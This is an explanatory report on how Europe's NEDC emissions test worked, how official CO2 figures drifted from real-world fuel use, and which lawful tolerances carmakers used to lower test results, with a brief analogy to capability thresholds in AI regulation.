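# Vehicle emissions tests and what they show about firms optimizing to regulatory measures

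## How a car's official emissions figure is made and used

A vehicle emissions test measures what leaves a car's exhaust under fixed conditions, so that regulators can hold every model to the same standard. In the European Union, a carmaker may not sell a new model until a national authority has certified that it meets the rules, a step called type approval. The emissions figures for type approval came from one laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), from the 1990s until its phase-out began in 2017.

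On that test, the average official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure for new cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017), part of a series from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Emissions on the road fell much less. European car testing has become a well-documented case of firms improving their results on a regulatory test faster than they reduce the emissions it is supposed to measure.

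### From the test track to the declared value

An approval covers a whole type of vehicle, although the laboratory tests only one car or a few. The United Nations' *Regulation No. 15* (1970), an early set of European rules on exhaust gases, defines a type as vehicles that do not differ in essentials such as weight class and engine characteristics. The carmaker applies with a detailed description of the engine and gives a representative car to a testing body, called the technical service, which runs the tests. If the car passes, the authority approves the type, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

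**Choosing the car.** Carmakers need approval before they can sell a model, so the test often takes place before normal production begins. *Mind the Gap* (2014), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, lists as a weakness of the system that carmakers submit specially prepared prototypes or pre-production cars, which do not represent the cars customers later buy. Some of this is hard to avoid, since there are no ordinary examples of a model on the road before it goes on sale.

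**Measuring the road load.** A car moving at a steady speed has to overcome the resistance of the air, its tyres and its drivetrain. This total resistance is the road load. A car on rollers does not move through the air at all, so the laboratory needs to know the road load beforehand. Engineers find it with a coast-down test, which Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015), in *From Laboratory to Road*, describe as part of the approval procedure. On an outdoor track, a driver brings the car up to speed, takes it out of gear and lets it roll. The faster it slows, the greater the resistance. Engineers usually fit the results to a curve of the form

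F(v) = a + b·v + c·v²

where F is the resisting force, v is the speed, and a, b and c are the road load coefficients of that car. The last term grows with the square of the speed and mostly reflects air drag.

Suppose a 1,200 kg car takes 10 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h. It decelerates at about 0.28 metres per second squared, so a force of roughly 333 newtons is holding it back. If the same car took 11 seconds, the calculated force would be about 303 newtons, or 9% less. The rollers would then resist the car less, and the engine would burn less fuel in the test.

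In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels rest on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers with adjustable resistance. Pastorello and Mellios (2016), in *Explaining road transport emissions*, a guide for the European Environment Agency, write that the rollers must simulate the car's inertia as well as its road load. Before the test, the car stands for at least six hours at 20 to 30°C. A driver then follows a test cycle, a schedule that sets the speed for every second. For cars with a manual gearbox, the NEDC also set when the driver changed gear.

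**Analysing the exhaust.** Equipment collects the exhaust in bags during the drive, and instruments measure the contents. According to an expert statement to the German Bundestag, this method gives a precise total for each gas at the end of the cycle. Dividing the total by the distance gives grams per kilometre. The total does not show when the car emitted most, but laboratories can also record the gases continuously.

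Under the NEDC rules, the carmaker declared the official CO2 figure, and the laboratory measurement could exceed it by up to 4%, according to Schmidt's 2019 report for the German Environment Agency, *Entwicklung einer neuen, harmonisierten Testprozedur im Rahmen der Fahrzyklusentwicklung (WLTP) für Pkw*. A carmaker that declared 120 g/km could keep that figure if the car measured up to 124.8 g/km. The declared value then applied to every car of the approved type.

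The 1970 regulation also allowed production cars to emit more than the car tested for approval. For cars with a reference weight between 1,020 and 1,250 kg, the limit was 134 grams of carbon monoxide per test at approval and 161 grams, about 20% more, for a car that inspectors later took from production.

### The New European Driving Cycle

The NEDC combined an urban schedule from the 1970 rules with a faster, extra-urban one added around 1990. The stated purpose of the 1970 rules was to check average emissions "in a congested urban area after a cold start". DieselNet's *Emission Test Cycles*, a technical reference, gives Paris and Rome as examples of the traffic the urban schedule's designers had in mind. Schmidt traces the combined test to European directives of 1970 and 1991. A change effective from 2000 removed a 40-second warm-up before sampling, so the measurement included the cold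 start.

DieselNet lists these values for the two parts and for the whole test:

| | Urban part (driven four times) | Extra-urban part | Whole NEDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 195 s | 400 s | 1,180 s |
| Time standing still | 57 s | 39 s | 267 s |
| Average speed, with stops | 18.4 km/h | 62.6 km/h | 33.4 km/h |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Strongest acceleration | 1.04 m/s² | 0.83 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² |

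The drive lasts just under 20 minutes and covers about 11 km. The car stands still for more than a fifth of that time and accelerates very gently. In the urban part, the driver takes 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, including two gear changes.

Accelerations of this kind suited the rollers of the time. The 1970 regulation required a brake and a flywheel. To set the brake, engineers drove the car on a level road at a steady 50 km/h and measured the vacuum at the engine's air intake, which shows how hard the engine is working. They then put the car on the rollers, adjusted the brake until the vacuum was the same, and normally kept that setting for the rest of the test.

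A flywheel simulated the car's inertia, which could be set only in steps. Schmidt explains that the European rules sorted cars into inertia classes because older rollers used separate metal discs. Every car between 1,020 and 1,250 kg was tested with an equivalent inertia of 1,130 kg, so a car at the top of that class was in effect 120 kg too light. The force left out by such an error is proportional to acceleration, so a gentle driving schedule kept the inaccuracy small. At 1 m/s² the missing force is 120 newtons, and at 0.5 m/s² it is 60.

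It is less certain that the machines were the reason for the schedule. The regulation does not explain its rates of acceleration. VDA, the German carmakers' association, writes in *Fakten und Argumente zum Kraftstoffverbrauch* that they are moderate because every car has to be able to manage them. The rules lend this some support, since the 1970 text includes instructions for cars that cannot accelerate in the prescribed time, and a later version of the extra-urban part stops at 90 km/h for low-powered cars. Both reasons may well have contributed.

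The European test cycle, the NEDC, could have been based on real driving. The trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International contrasts it, a series of constant accelerations and steady cruises, with the American cycle, which goes back to a real drive around Los Angeles in 1968. Kuhler and Karstens (1978), in *Improved Driving Cycle for Testing Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, compared data on driving in European cities with the existing test cycles, found the American cycle a good approximation and proposed an improved version of it. Later, the project behind *Driving Cycles for Emission Measurements Under European Conditions* recorded more than 8,200 ordinary trips in 58 private cars. The NEDC nevertheless stayed in use until its replacement began in 2017.

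The test cycle was also later used to measure CO2 emissions and fuel consumption, although it was not designed for that purpose. The 1970 regulation set limits for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) from petrol engines. It set no limit for CO2, which was measured only to support the other readings. In a separate test at idling speed, laboratories used the CO2 reading to correct the carbon monoxide figure for exhaust diluted with air. For the driving test, the regulation recommended measuring CO2 as a check on the analyses. Steven (2006), in *Investigations for an Amendment of the EU Directive 93/116/EC*, records that measuring CO2 and fuel consumption became compulsory for cars with Directive 93/116/EC.

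The VDA presents the NEDC as progress, and it is partly right. Before 1996, the official fuel figure combined three drives, two of them at constant speed, and a car uses far more fuel when it accelerates. The NEDC was stricter, and every model was tested under the same conditions, which buyers need in order to compare cars. Tietge and colleagues accept the value of a reproducible test, but their 2015 edition calls the NEDC poorly suited to determining fuel consumption or CO2 emissions. These views are compatible because a test can rank cars under equal conditions and still give a poor estimate of how much fuel each one uses on the road.

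### Carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides

The same drive on the rollers produces figures for several gases. The law treats the two that matter most here very differently.

Nearly all the carbon in petrol or diesel turns into carbon dioxide (CO2) when the fuel burns, so a car that uses 10% less of the same fuel emits 10% less CO2. Researchers therefore often use figures for fuel consumption and CO2 emissions interchangeably.

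Regulation 443/2009 set a CO2 target for the average of new cars, so no single car has to stay below a limit. The target was 130 g/km by 2015 and then 95 g/km by 2021. The regulation followed about ten years of voluntary commitments that had achieved little, and it introduced penalties for carmakers that exceed their targets. A carmaker can lower its average by reducing the official figure of any model. If a model accounts for a tenth of a carmaker's sales and its official figure falls by 6 g/km, the carmaker's average falls by 0.6 g/km.

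Governments also base vehicle taxes and incentives for cleaner cars on the official figure, and showroom labels show buyers the matching fuel consumption figure. A lower value can therefore bring a carmaker closer to its target, reduce the customer's tax and make the car look cheaper to run. Some tax systems work in bands, so a small reduction may not change the tax, but carmakers generally benefit from each gram they cut from the official figure.

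**Nitrogen oxides** (NOx) form when nitrogen from the air reacts with oxygen in the heat of the engine. The amount a car emits depends on how the engine runs and how well the exhaust system cleans the gas. One of these oxides, nitrogen dioxide, is toxic, and Pastorello and Mellios report that levels beside European roads still widely exceeded the annual limit for outdoor air.

Each type of car must stay below a fixed NOx limit to be approved. The limits are set in numbered "Euro" stages. For diesel cars, the limit was 0.180 g/km under Euro 5, from 2009, and 0.080 g/km under Euro 6, from 2014.

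For example, a diesel car that emits 0.079 g/km in the Euro 6 test passes. A car that emits 0.040 g/km also passes, but the limit gives its maker no extra benefit for the cleaner result. A car that emits 0.081 g/km fails, and the carmaker cannot sell it.

A carmaker therefore has a reason to keep lowering a car's CO2 figure, even by a single gram. It has a very strong reason to get NOx under the limit but, as far as the test is concerned, no reason to reduce it further. Until on-road tests joined the approval procedure, the NOx limit applied only to what the car emitted in the laboratory.

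### The gap between the test and the road

To compare official CO2 figures with everyday driving, researchers express the difference as a percentage of the official value:

gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions × 100%

For example, if a car has an official value of 120 g/km and emits 168 g/km on the road, the gap is 48 g/km, or 40% of the official value. The owner also buys 40% more fuel than the official figure implies.

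The gap is larger as a percentage of the official value than as a percentage of the road figure. In the example, the difference of 48 g/km is 40% of the official 120 g/km but only about 29% of the road figure of 168 g/km. The gap can also grow while the car's road emissions stay the same. If a new version still emits 168 g/km in traffic but its official value drops from 140 to 120 g/km, the gap doubles from 20% to 40%.

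Real-world emissions are harder to measure than the official value because people drive in different ways and in different places. Tietge and colleagues collect fuel records from many cars, about 1.1 million in the 2017 edition of their report, so that unusual drivers largely cancel out. They found an average gap of 42% between real-world and official emissions for 2016. The European Commission now calculates a gap by comparing data from meters inside new cars, which the European Environment Agency publishes, with the results of the newer laboratory test.

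A test can be unrealistic even when the gap is small. The Dutch research institute TNO (2016) concluded that the small gaps of earlier years were accidental and had never shown the NEDC to be representative of real driving. The trend over time is therefore more informative than the gap in any one year. If the gap has grown a lot while the way people drive has changed little, the cars or the way carmakers test them must have changed.

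### Goodhart's law and the interest from AI regulation

Goodhart's law is the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about British monetary policy, where measures of the money supply became less reliable guides to the economy once policymakers tried to set policy by them.

People who work on AI rules have taken an interest in car testing because some of those rules also attach duties to a test result. A law or a developer's own policy may require extra safeguards once a model's measured ability reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. The developer often runs the test itself, before release, and has a say in how it is done. Such a threshold is more like the NOx limit than the CO2 target, because a result just under it has the same legal effect as one far below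 it.

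## How far official figures drifted from the road under the old test

The fullest record of the gap under the NEDC is *From Laboratory to Road*, a series from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). It grew out of a 2012 report that used data on 28,000 cars from a German website, in which the gap rose from 7% for cars built in 2001 to 21% for cars built in 2010. The sixth edition, which Tietge and colleagues published in January 2019, covers about 1.3 million cars from eight countries and puts the average gap at 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017.

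### Where the road figures come from

No European authority ran a large programme to measure fuel use on the road in those years, so the ICCT gathered data that others had recorded. About 70% of the cars come from company fleets, with data supplied through fuel cards and leasing firms. Nearly all the others come from private drivers who recorded their own fuel use. Magazines, motoring clubs and testing firms contributed fewer than 8,000 cars. The table shows nine of the fifteen sources.

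| Source | Country | Origin of the road figure | Cars | Gap in first year | Gap in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spritmonitor.de | Germany | Drivers log fuel and mileage online | 186,940 | 7% (2001) | 37% |
| HonestJohn.co.uk | UK | Drivers enter their miles per gallon | 152,195 | 11% (2001) | 29% |
| Fiches-Auto.fr | France | Estimates in owners' reviews | 32,984 | 10% (2001) | 35% |
| German Mobility Panel | Germany | Survey households keep a fuel log for eight weeks | 7,242 | 9% (2001) | 36% |
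| Travelcard | Netherlands | Fuel card for company cars | 356,032 | 8% (2005) | 42% |
| Auto Bild | Germany | Magazine test on a 155 km route | 2,717 | 14% (2008) | 32% |
| auto motor und sport | Germany | Magazine test drives | 2,649 | 21% (2003) | 44% |
| km77.com | Spain | One driver on a 500 km route | 311 | 37% (2010) | 48% |
| Touring Club Schweiz | Switzerland | About 3,000 km per car | 297 (since 2001) | 0% (1996) | 35% |

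The other six include LeasePlan, a leasing company with about 250,000 cars in Germany, and Allstar, a British fuel card with about 242,000.

Each kind of source has its own errors. Spritmonitor users fill the tank completely at the start and record every fuel purchase after that, which gives a reliable road figure. The official value is less certain, because the researchers usually had to look it up in a database by model, engine and gearbox. For about 72,000 cars, they could compare it with the official value the owner had entered. The two agreed closely for most cars, but choosing one over the other still changed the average gap for a year by up to 5 percentage points, mostly in recent years. On the French site, many owners guess, and the round numbers they enter make the gap about 2 points too large. Fuel cards record the litres automatically, but the driver has to report the mileage.

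Test drives are more controlled, but they cover few cars, and their results depend heavily on route and speed. In 2016 km77.com lowered the top speed of its drives to the Spanish limits and started them about 90 minutes later, in heavier traffic. For the twenty cars tested under both procedures, the gap between official and on-road figures was 18 points smaller under the new one. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on a judgement about what normal driving is.

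The direction of the change is much less doubtful. Tietge and colleagues state that the gap grew in all fifteen sources, although one of them, the British testing firm Emissions Analytics, has figures only from 2012 onward, and its gap was slightly lower in 2017 (34%) than in 2012 (36%), after peaking at 41% in between. The gap rose by more than 10 percentage points in all nine sources in the table.

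The researchers calculate one European figure by averaging the private-car sources, weighted by number of cars, and doing the same for company cars. They then give the two averages equal weight, assuming that private buyers and companies each buy half of all new cars. For 2017 the average gap was 36% for private cars and 42% for company cars, which gives 39% overall. Company cars probably have a larger gap because employers usually pay for the fuel and because the cars spend more time on motorways.

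### The rise and what it did to claimed progress

The average official value for new EU cars is public, so the researchers could estimate road emissions by adding the gap that they found on Spritmonitor. These are their figures for selected years, with the difference and the gap worked out from them:

| Year | Official (g/km) | Road estimate (g/km) | Difference (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
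| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 12 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 19 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 26 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 39 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 44 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 45 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 44 | 37% |

The gap began to grow fastest around 2009, when the EU adopted binding CO2 targets. Official values had been falling by about 1% a year, and the rate then rose to about 3%. The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, according to the ICCT fact sheet *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016).

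According to the same fact sheet, less than half of the official reduction since 2001 was achieved on the road. In the table, the official average fell by 51 g/km (30%) from 2001 to 2017, while the road estimate fell by 19 g/km (about 10%), a little over a third as much. Only 6 g/km of the fall in the road estimate came after 2010.

The gap meant that drivers paid more for fuel than the official figure suggested. In 2017 the average new car used 5.1 litres per 100 km in the test. A car that uses 39% more needs an extra 2 litres per 100 km, or about 300 litres over 15,000 km. At €1.30 a litre, that is roughly €390 a year, in line with the estimate of about €400 by Tietge and colleagues. The 2016 fact sheet gives €450. An accurate label would not have reduced the fuel a given car burned, but it would have let buyers budget properly or choose another car.

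After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Carmakers had met the 2015 target two years early and had little immediate need to cut official values further. In 2017 the average official value did not fall, for the first time on record. Sales of diesel cars, which have a larger gap than petrol cars, also dropped after the diesel emissions scandal of September 2015. Carmakers may also have held back new models until the new test arrived, used up most of the room for tuning, or become more careful under public scrutiny. Tietge and colleagues think several of these causes contributed and call for more research.

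### Why the editions disagree

The published gap for the same cars varies by source. The 2017 edition gives a gap of 42% for 2016, and the 2018 edition gives about 40%. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the peak, also in 2016, at around 37%. For 2001, the three figures are 9%, 8% and 4%, respectively.

The 2018 edition differs from the 2017 edition mostly because it has new data. Drivers keep adding records to the websites, and the German Mobility Panel became a source in 2018. Four sources, all company fleets, sent no new data that year, which left Travelcard as the only source for company cars built in 2017. Travelcard had shown the smallest gap of the company fleets for 2016, at 41%, while the Belgian fleet had shown the largest, at 54%. The company average for 2017 may therefore be somewhat low.

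For cars approved under the NEDC, the 2026 report instead uses only Spritmonitor data, leaves out plug-in hybrids, and weights each car by the number of similar cars registered in Germany. Most Spritmonitor users drive their own cars, so company cars have little effect on the result. Using Spritmonitor alone largely explains the lower peak, because its data already gave 38% for 2016 in the 2017 edition. It does not explain the 4% for 2001, a year for which Spritmonitor data had earlier given 7%. The 3-point difference presumably comes from the weighting, stricter filters for implausible values, or a different way of matching each car to its official figure.

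Díaz and colleagues write that companies buy around 60% of new cars in Europe, whereas the earlier editions assumed half. Using the 60% share would raise the European average for 2017 only slightly, from 39% to just under 40%.

The gap between official and road figures grew by 32 or 33 percentage points between 2001 and 2016, depending on the edition. The editions differ in how large they put the gap itself. Progress on the road still falls short of official progress after the change of method. Díaz and colleagues report that average official values under the NEDC fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, while road emissions fell by only 12%.

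### Rival explanations

Some difference between laboratory and road is normal. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a research review, found a gap of 30 to 40% and confirmed that driving behaviour, vehicle configuration and traffic strongly influence it. Such factors can explain why a gap exists, but they can explain its growth only if they changed over the years, since hills, cold mornings and traffic jams already raised fuel use in 2001.

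About a third of the rise in the percentage gap is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated as a percentage of an official value that was shrinking. If every car had always emitted 12 g/km more than its official value, the gap would still have grown from 7% at 170 g/km to 10% at 118 g/km. But Tietge and colleagues show in the 2017 edition that the difference between the official value and the road figure grew from 12 to 49 g/km among cars on Spritmonitor, and the arithmetic explains none of that growth. When they held official values at their 2001 level, the gap still rose from 7 to 29%, compared with about 40% on the usual calculation.

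Faster driving cannot explain most of the growth in the gap. Spritmonitor users can describe their own driving style. Compared with drivers who call their style balanced, economical drivers had a gap 7 points smaller and fast drivers one 9 points larger. Even if every driver had been economical in 2001 and fast in 2016, this would add only 16 points, about half of the observed rise. In fact, the shares of the three styles stayed fairly constant, and the gap grew within each of them. Self-descriptions are weak evidence taken alone, but the gap also grew in Swiss tests by Touring Club Schweiz, which reports that neither its driver nor the way of driving has changed. Its gap went from zero in 1996 to 35% in 2017, although it tested only about 20 cars a year. Driving style can explain why one owner's gap is larger than another's, and probably part of the difference between company and private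 cars.

**Air conditioning and other equipment.** Air conditioning and entertainment systems are off during the laboratory test. Once every car has them, they add a roughly constant amount to fuel use on the road. While they were becoming more common, they could also widen the gap, and Tietge and colleagues count them among the contributors. The effect seems to have been fairly small, since the Spanish tests were done with the air conditioning off and their gap still rose from 37% to 48% between 2010 and 2017 under the original procedure.

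Stop/start systems save some fuel on the road but usually more in the test, because they switch the engine off when the car stands still, which it does for more than a fifth of the NEDC. Hybrids have a similar problem, and on Spritmonitor their gap grew from 22% for cars built in 2004 to 47% for those built in 2017. The average gap can therefore grow as more people buy cars with these technologies. Whether this counts as tuning to the test is debatable, because a carmaker may install a stop/start system for its real savings and still know how well it does in the laboratory.

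Petrol blended with ethanol and diesel blended with biodiesel contain less energy per litre, so drivers buy more litres. That could inflate the gap between official and real-world consumption when it is calculated from fuel purchases. But newer test fuels contain the same blends, so the distortion mainly affects older cars. It makes their gap look too large and, if anything, makes the later growth in the gap look smaller than it was.

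People who log every tank of fuel may not drive like everyone else. If they are unusually careful, Spritmonitor will understate the gap, but it will do so every year. Self-selection could explain the rise only if the mix of users had changed a great deal. The Mobility Panel is a useful check because it recruits households at random within groups that reflect the German population, then adjusts for remaining differences. Its gap rose from 9 to 36%, against 7 to 37% on Spritmonitor. People may refuse to take part in the panel, and it includes only 26 cars built in 2017, but the two series agree closely over the whole period.

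The records for single models give a stronger reason to look at the cars and how carmakers test them. On Spritmonitor, a model's gap tends to jump when a new version comes out and then stay level until the next one. Tietge and colleagues show this for the Volkswagen Passat, whose gap jumped after a redesign in 2010 and a new generation in 2014. The Škoda Octavia's gap was smaller than its rivals' until the third generation arrived in 2013, then caught up. Driving habits, weather and fuel blends change gradually and affect old and new versions alike, but a new version needs a new type approval, and its official value usually falls.

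New technology and test-specific tuning both arrive with a new model, so the jumps alone do not separate their effects. According to Tietge and colleagues, other studies that have tried to do so attribute most of the gap's growth to carmakers' use of tolerances and loopholes in the test procedure, and smaller parts to technology.

### The United States, Japan and China

The gap also grew outside Europe. In *From Laboratory to Road International*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2017) compared more than 1.5 million cars in four markets and converted the results to a common scale based on the NEDC. The first two columns of figures show their results for new cars in 2014, and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

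| Market | Official test | Official (g/km) | Road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | NEDC | 123 | 169 | 37% |
| United States | Two-cycle test used for fuel economy rules | 157 | 206 | 31% |
| Japan | JC08 | 115 | 168 | 46% |
| China | NEDC | 168 | 209 | 24% |

Japan had the largest gap between official and on-road figures in 2014, but Europe's grew fastest between 2001 and 2014. A gap can be large because the test was always undemanding.

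China used the same test cycle as Europe, and its gap between official and real-world fuel consumption kept growing after Europe's had levelled off. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of real-world fuel consumption of light-duty vehicles in China*, analysed about 2.1 million cars whose owners track their fuel in a mobile app. The gap rose from 14% for the 2007 model year to 37% for 2021, and 9 percentage points of that rise came after 2017. Part of the rise reflects a shift to automatic cars, which have a larger gap than manual ones and came to make up almost the whole sample. But the gap for automatic cars alone also rose, from 17% to 38%, so the shift cannot account for most of the increase.

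The United States has two official figures for each car. Regulators use results from two laboratory cycles to check whether carmakers comply with the standards, and these results make cars look more efficient than they are on the road, much as the NEDC did. Buyers see a label based on five cycles, and Tietge and colleagues found the label values the most realistic of all the official figures they examined. Regulators don't correct the compliance figures for the gap, but they use an adjustment factor to convert them into road values when estimating what a new standard will save.

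The gap in the United States also grew more slowly than Europe's. Growth sped up in Europe after the CO2 standards of 2009 but slowed in the United States after the government reintroduced fuel economy standards in 2012. Tietge and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to enforcement. American authorities check coast-down results, test cars from the production line and from owners, and fine carmakers that misstate fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority that could order recalls or impose fines. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two markets cannot prove it, because American tests, cars and fuel prices also differ from European ones. The comparison does show that official figures don't necessarily drift faster after a government sets a CO2 or fuel economy standard.

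## How carmakers lowered the test result

A carmaker could lower a car's official CO2 figure at every stage of the approval test, from the coast-down on the track to the value it declared at the end. The law permitted most of the methods, either explicitly or because it did not mention them. Many lowered the figure by only 2 to 4% each, but a carmaker could use all of them on the same car.

To measure how much the stages contributed, Kadijk and Ligterink of the Dutch institute TNO repeated the coast-down test with eight cars in ordinary condition, most of them from a rental fleet (*Road load determination of passenger cars*, 2012). They inflated the tyres to the pressure on the sticker in the car, set the wheels to the middle of the specified alignment range and nearly filled the tanks. They then drove five of the cars through the NEDC on rollers, using both the carmaker's road load and the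 one they had measured.

With the carmaker's road load, the five cars emitted on average 11.8% more CO2 than their official values. With TNO's, they emitted 23.4% more, so a car with an official value of 130 g/km would emit about 160 g/km on the same test cycle. Roughly half of the total difference came from the track and half from the laboratory or on paper. The sample was small, but the total difference was at least 19% for each car.

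### On the test track

Low rolling resistance helps a great deal in the NEDC because the car drives slowly for most of it. At a steady speed on a level road, the resisting force is approximately

F = C·m·g + ½·ρ·A·v²

The first term is the rolling resistance, where C is the rolling coefficient, m the mass of the car and g the acceleration due to gravity. The second term is the air drag, where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), A is the drag area and v is the speed. For a 1,400 kg car with a rolling coefficient of 0.010 and a drag area of 0.7 m², the forces are as follows:

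| | At 33.4 km/h (NEDC average) | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling resistance | 137 N | 137 N |
| Air drag | 36 N | 467 N |
| Total | 173 N | 604 N |
| Saving from 10% less rolling resistance | 13.7 N (8%) | 13.7 N (2%) |

A driver on the motorway would barely notice the saving, but it makes a clear difference in the test. Kadijk and Ligterink assume that an engine emits about 600 g of CO2 for each kilowatt-hour of work. Pushing against 100 newtons of resistance for one kilometre takes 0.028 kWh, so every 100 newtons adds about 17 g/km. The 13.7 newtons in the example account for about 2.3 g/km.

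TNO found differences on the track that were several times larger. Its measured road load exceeded the carmakers' figures by 61% at 20 km/h but by only 18% at 120 km/h. A nearly constant force missing from the carmakers' figures would produce this pattern, and such a force is more likely to come from the tyres, bearings, brakes or the track itself than from the shape of the body. A missing force of 80 to 120 newtons, typical of the newer cars, corresponds to 13 to 20 g/km.

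The difference also seems to have grown. TNO's road load, weighted by the speeds of the NEDC, was 19% above the carmaker's figure for two Euro 4 cars and 37% above it for six newer ones. Two of the newer cars were later versions of the older pair, and their approved road loads were 18% and 6% lower than their predecessors'. When TNO measured them at 80 km/h, one needed 7% less power than its predecessor and the other needed 10% more. Kadijk and Ligterink warn that such pairs are hard to compare, since one test took place at 3°C and some of the newer cars had wider tyres and bearings that were not fully run in.

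A hard, narrow or highly inflated tyre usually wastes less energy as it rolls. For one model from 2008, the carmaker's coast-down test used 215 mm wide tyres inflated to 310 kilopascals, while TNO's test car had 235 mm tyres at 230 kilopascals. Kadijk and Ligterink count tyre choice among the things a carmaker could optimise within the procedure and recommend that the rules define tyres more closely. They did not measure the effect of tyres separately.

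**Preparing the car.** Transport & Environment's *Mind the Gap 2015* (2015) lists several ways to reduce resistance before a test. Mechanics could push the brake pads back so they did not touch the discs, adjust the wheel alignment, use special lubricants, and tape over gaps and protrusions in the bodywork. Kadijk and Ligterink mention similar measures and expect their combined effect to be significant, but do not give a figure for each.

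The legal position is less clear here than for tyres. The rules called for a car that represented its type, and customers don't drive with taped-up doors. But the rules gave little detail on how far carmakers could go in preparing the car. Neither source shows how many carmakers used each method.

Carmakers could legally choose a smooth track and a warm day for coast-down tests. According to Kadijk and Ligterink, most of these tests took place at 25 to 35°C. However, engineers had to correct the result to standard conditions, which removed part of the benefit.

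The slope rules had a larger loophole. A track could slope by up to 1.5%, and the car had to run in two opposite directions so that the effects of wind and slope would cancel out. However, the rules did not require the two runs to have opposite slopes. On a track with a crest in the middle, a car could roll downhill in both runs. Gravity would then push a 1,500 kg car forward with a force of 221 newtons, which Kadijk and Ligterink equate to about 37 g/km. This is the maximum possible effect, and they do not show that anyone used the loophole in full. The differences they measured were smaller, and the slopes of some major test tracks were confidential.

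### On the rollers

**Test mass.** Modern rollers can simulate any mass, but carmakers continued to use inertia classes that date from when rollers simulated mass with metal discs. Transport & Environment estimates that this lowered test results by about 4%. The regulation included these classes, so using them was lawful. A carmaker could also remove a few kilograms from a car to move it into a lower class.

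The 4% estimate looks too high to come from the weight classes alone. Kadijk and Ligterink calculated that a change of 200 kg shifts CO2 emissions by 4 to 5%. The car in the earlier example, in the class from 1,020 to 1,250 kg, was 120 kg too light on the rollers, which would lower its result by 2 to 3%. Optional equipment may account for some of the rest. All eight cars that TNO weighed were about 10 to 180 kg heavier than specified, although their nearly full fuel tanks may explain part of the difference.

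Before the driving test, the laboratory lets the car coast down on the rollers to check that they imitate the road load, the resistance a car meets on the road. The NEDC rules allowed the result to deviate by 5% at speeds above 30 km/h and by 10% below that. Kadijk and Ligterink note that a laboratory with more accurate equipment could set the load low and stay within these limits. In their example of a 1,500 kg car, the average road load over the NEDC is about 400 newtons, so a setting 5% too low would lower the test result by roughly 3 g/km of CO2. This is a calculation from the tolerance, and nobody has measured how often laboratories set the rollers low on purpose.

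Carmakers could lower the result by starting the test near the top of the permitted temperature range, 20 to 30°C. Oil is thinner when it is warm, so a car that starts at 29°C loses less energy to friction than one that starts at 21°C. Kadijk and Ligterink include a high starting temperature among the flexibilities of the test but give no separate figure for its effect.

In normal driving, the engine uses some fuel to turn an alternator that recharges the battery. The NEDC procedure had no specific rule about the starter battery's charge, so carmakers charged it fully from an external supply before the test to reduce the alternator's load. Transport & Environment estimates the benefit at about 2%, or 2.4 g/km for a car at 120 g/km. It also lists disconnecting the alternator as another technique, which is harder to defend because it changes the car as well as the test conditions.

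**Speed tolerances.** No driver can follow a speed schedule exactly, so the rules allowed small deviations. A skilled driver could lawfully use them to accelerate a little more gently or stay slightly below the prescribed speed. Air drag is about 3% lower at 118 km/h than at 120 km/h. TNO did not isolate the effect of this practice on CO2 emissions.

**Gear choice.** An engine usually burns less fuel when the car drives at the same speed in a higher gear. The NEDC fixed the gear changes for manual cars, so carmakers could gain little from gear choice during the test itself. They had more freedom with automatic gearboxes, whose software selects the gear, and in choosing gear ratios when designing the car. Transport & Environment includes the use of higher gears in its list but does not estimate the benefit.

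### The declared value

After the test, a carmaker could still lower the official figure by using the 4% tolerance on the declared value. According to Transport & Environment, the rule was meant to limit the amount of testing. Two tests of the same car never give exactly the same result, so without some tolerance a small deviation could mean testing the car again.

A tolerance for random variation should help the carmaker only some of the time, but Transport & Environment argues that carmakers systematically used it to declare lower values. This was expressly lawful. It was also the clearest case of a reduction on paper only, because neither the car nor the test changed.

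Small reductions add up when a carmaker combines them. Suppose a car would emit 130 g/km in a strict test and 143 g/km on the road, a gap of 10%. If the carmaker takes 4% off through the inertia class, 2% through the battery and 4% through the declared value, the official figure falls to about 117 g/km. The gap rises to 22%, although the owner uses as much fuel as before. Transport & Environment estimates that these three methods together lowered the average car's official figure by about 10 g/km.

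The 4% rule accounts for about a third of the 11.8% gap that Kadijk and Ligterink found between official values and their own tests using the carmakers' road loads. They suggest that careful driving, battery charging and the greater internal friction of used cars explain the rest. TNO (2016) reports a similar or larger gap from a later test programme, in which independent NEDC tests that followed the procedure generally came out 20 g/km above the official value. That figure excludes any savings from a favourable coast-down.

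### Designing for the cycle

The methods described so far exploit tolerances and gaps in the test procedure and mostly leave the customer's car unchanged. A carmaker could also design the car itself to do well under the conditions of the NEDC. The customer then receives the new technology, but its savings may be smaller on the road than in the test.

The NEDC requires little power from a modern engine. Kadijk and Ligterink calculate that the typical power demand corresponds to driving at about 40 km/h, which is less than 10% of the maximum power of any car they tested. Driving at 110 km/h or more lasts only 25 seconds and accounts for about 13% of the work done against the road load. Nearly all of an improvement in engine efficiency at light loads therefore shows up in the test result, while an improvement at motorway speeds has little effect on it.

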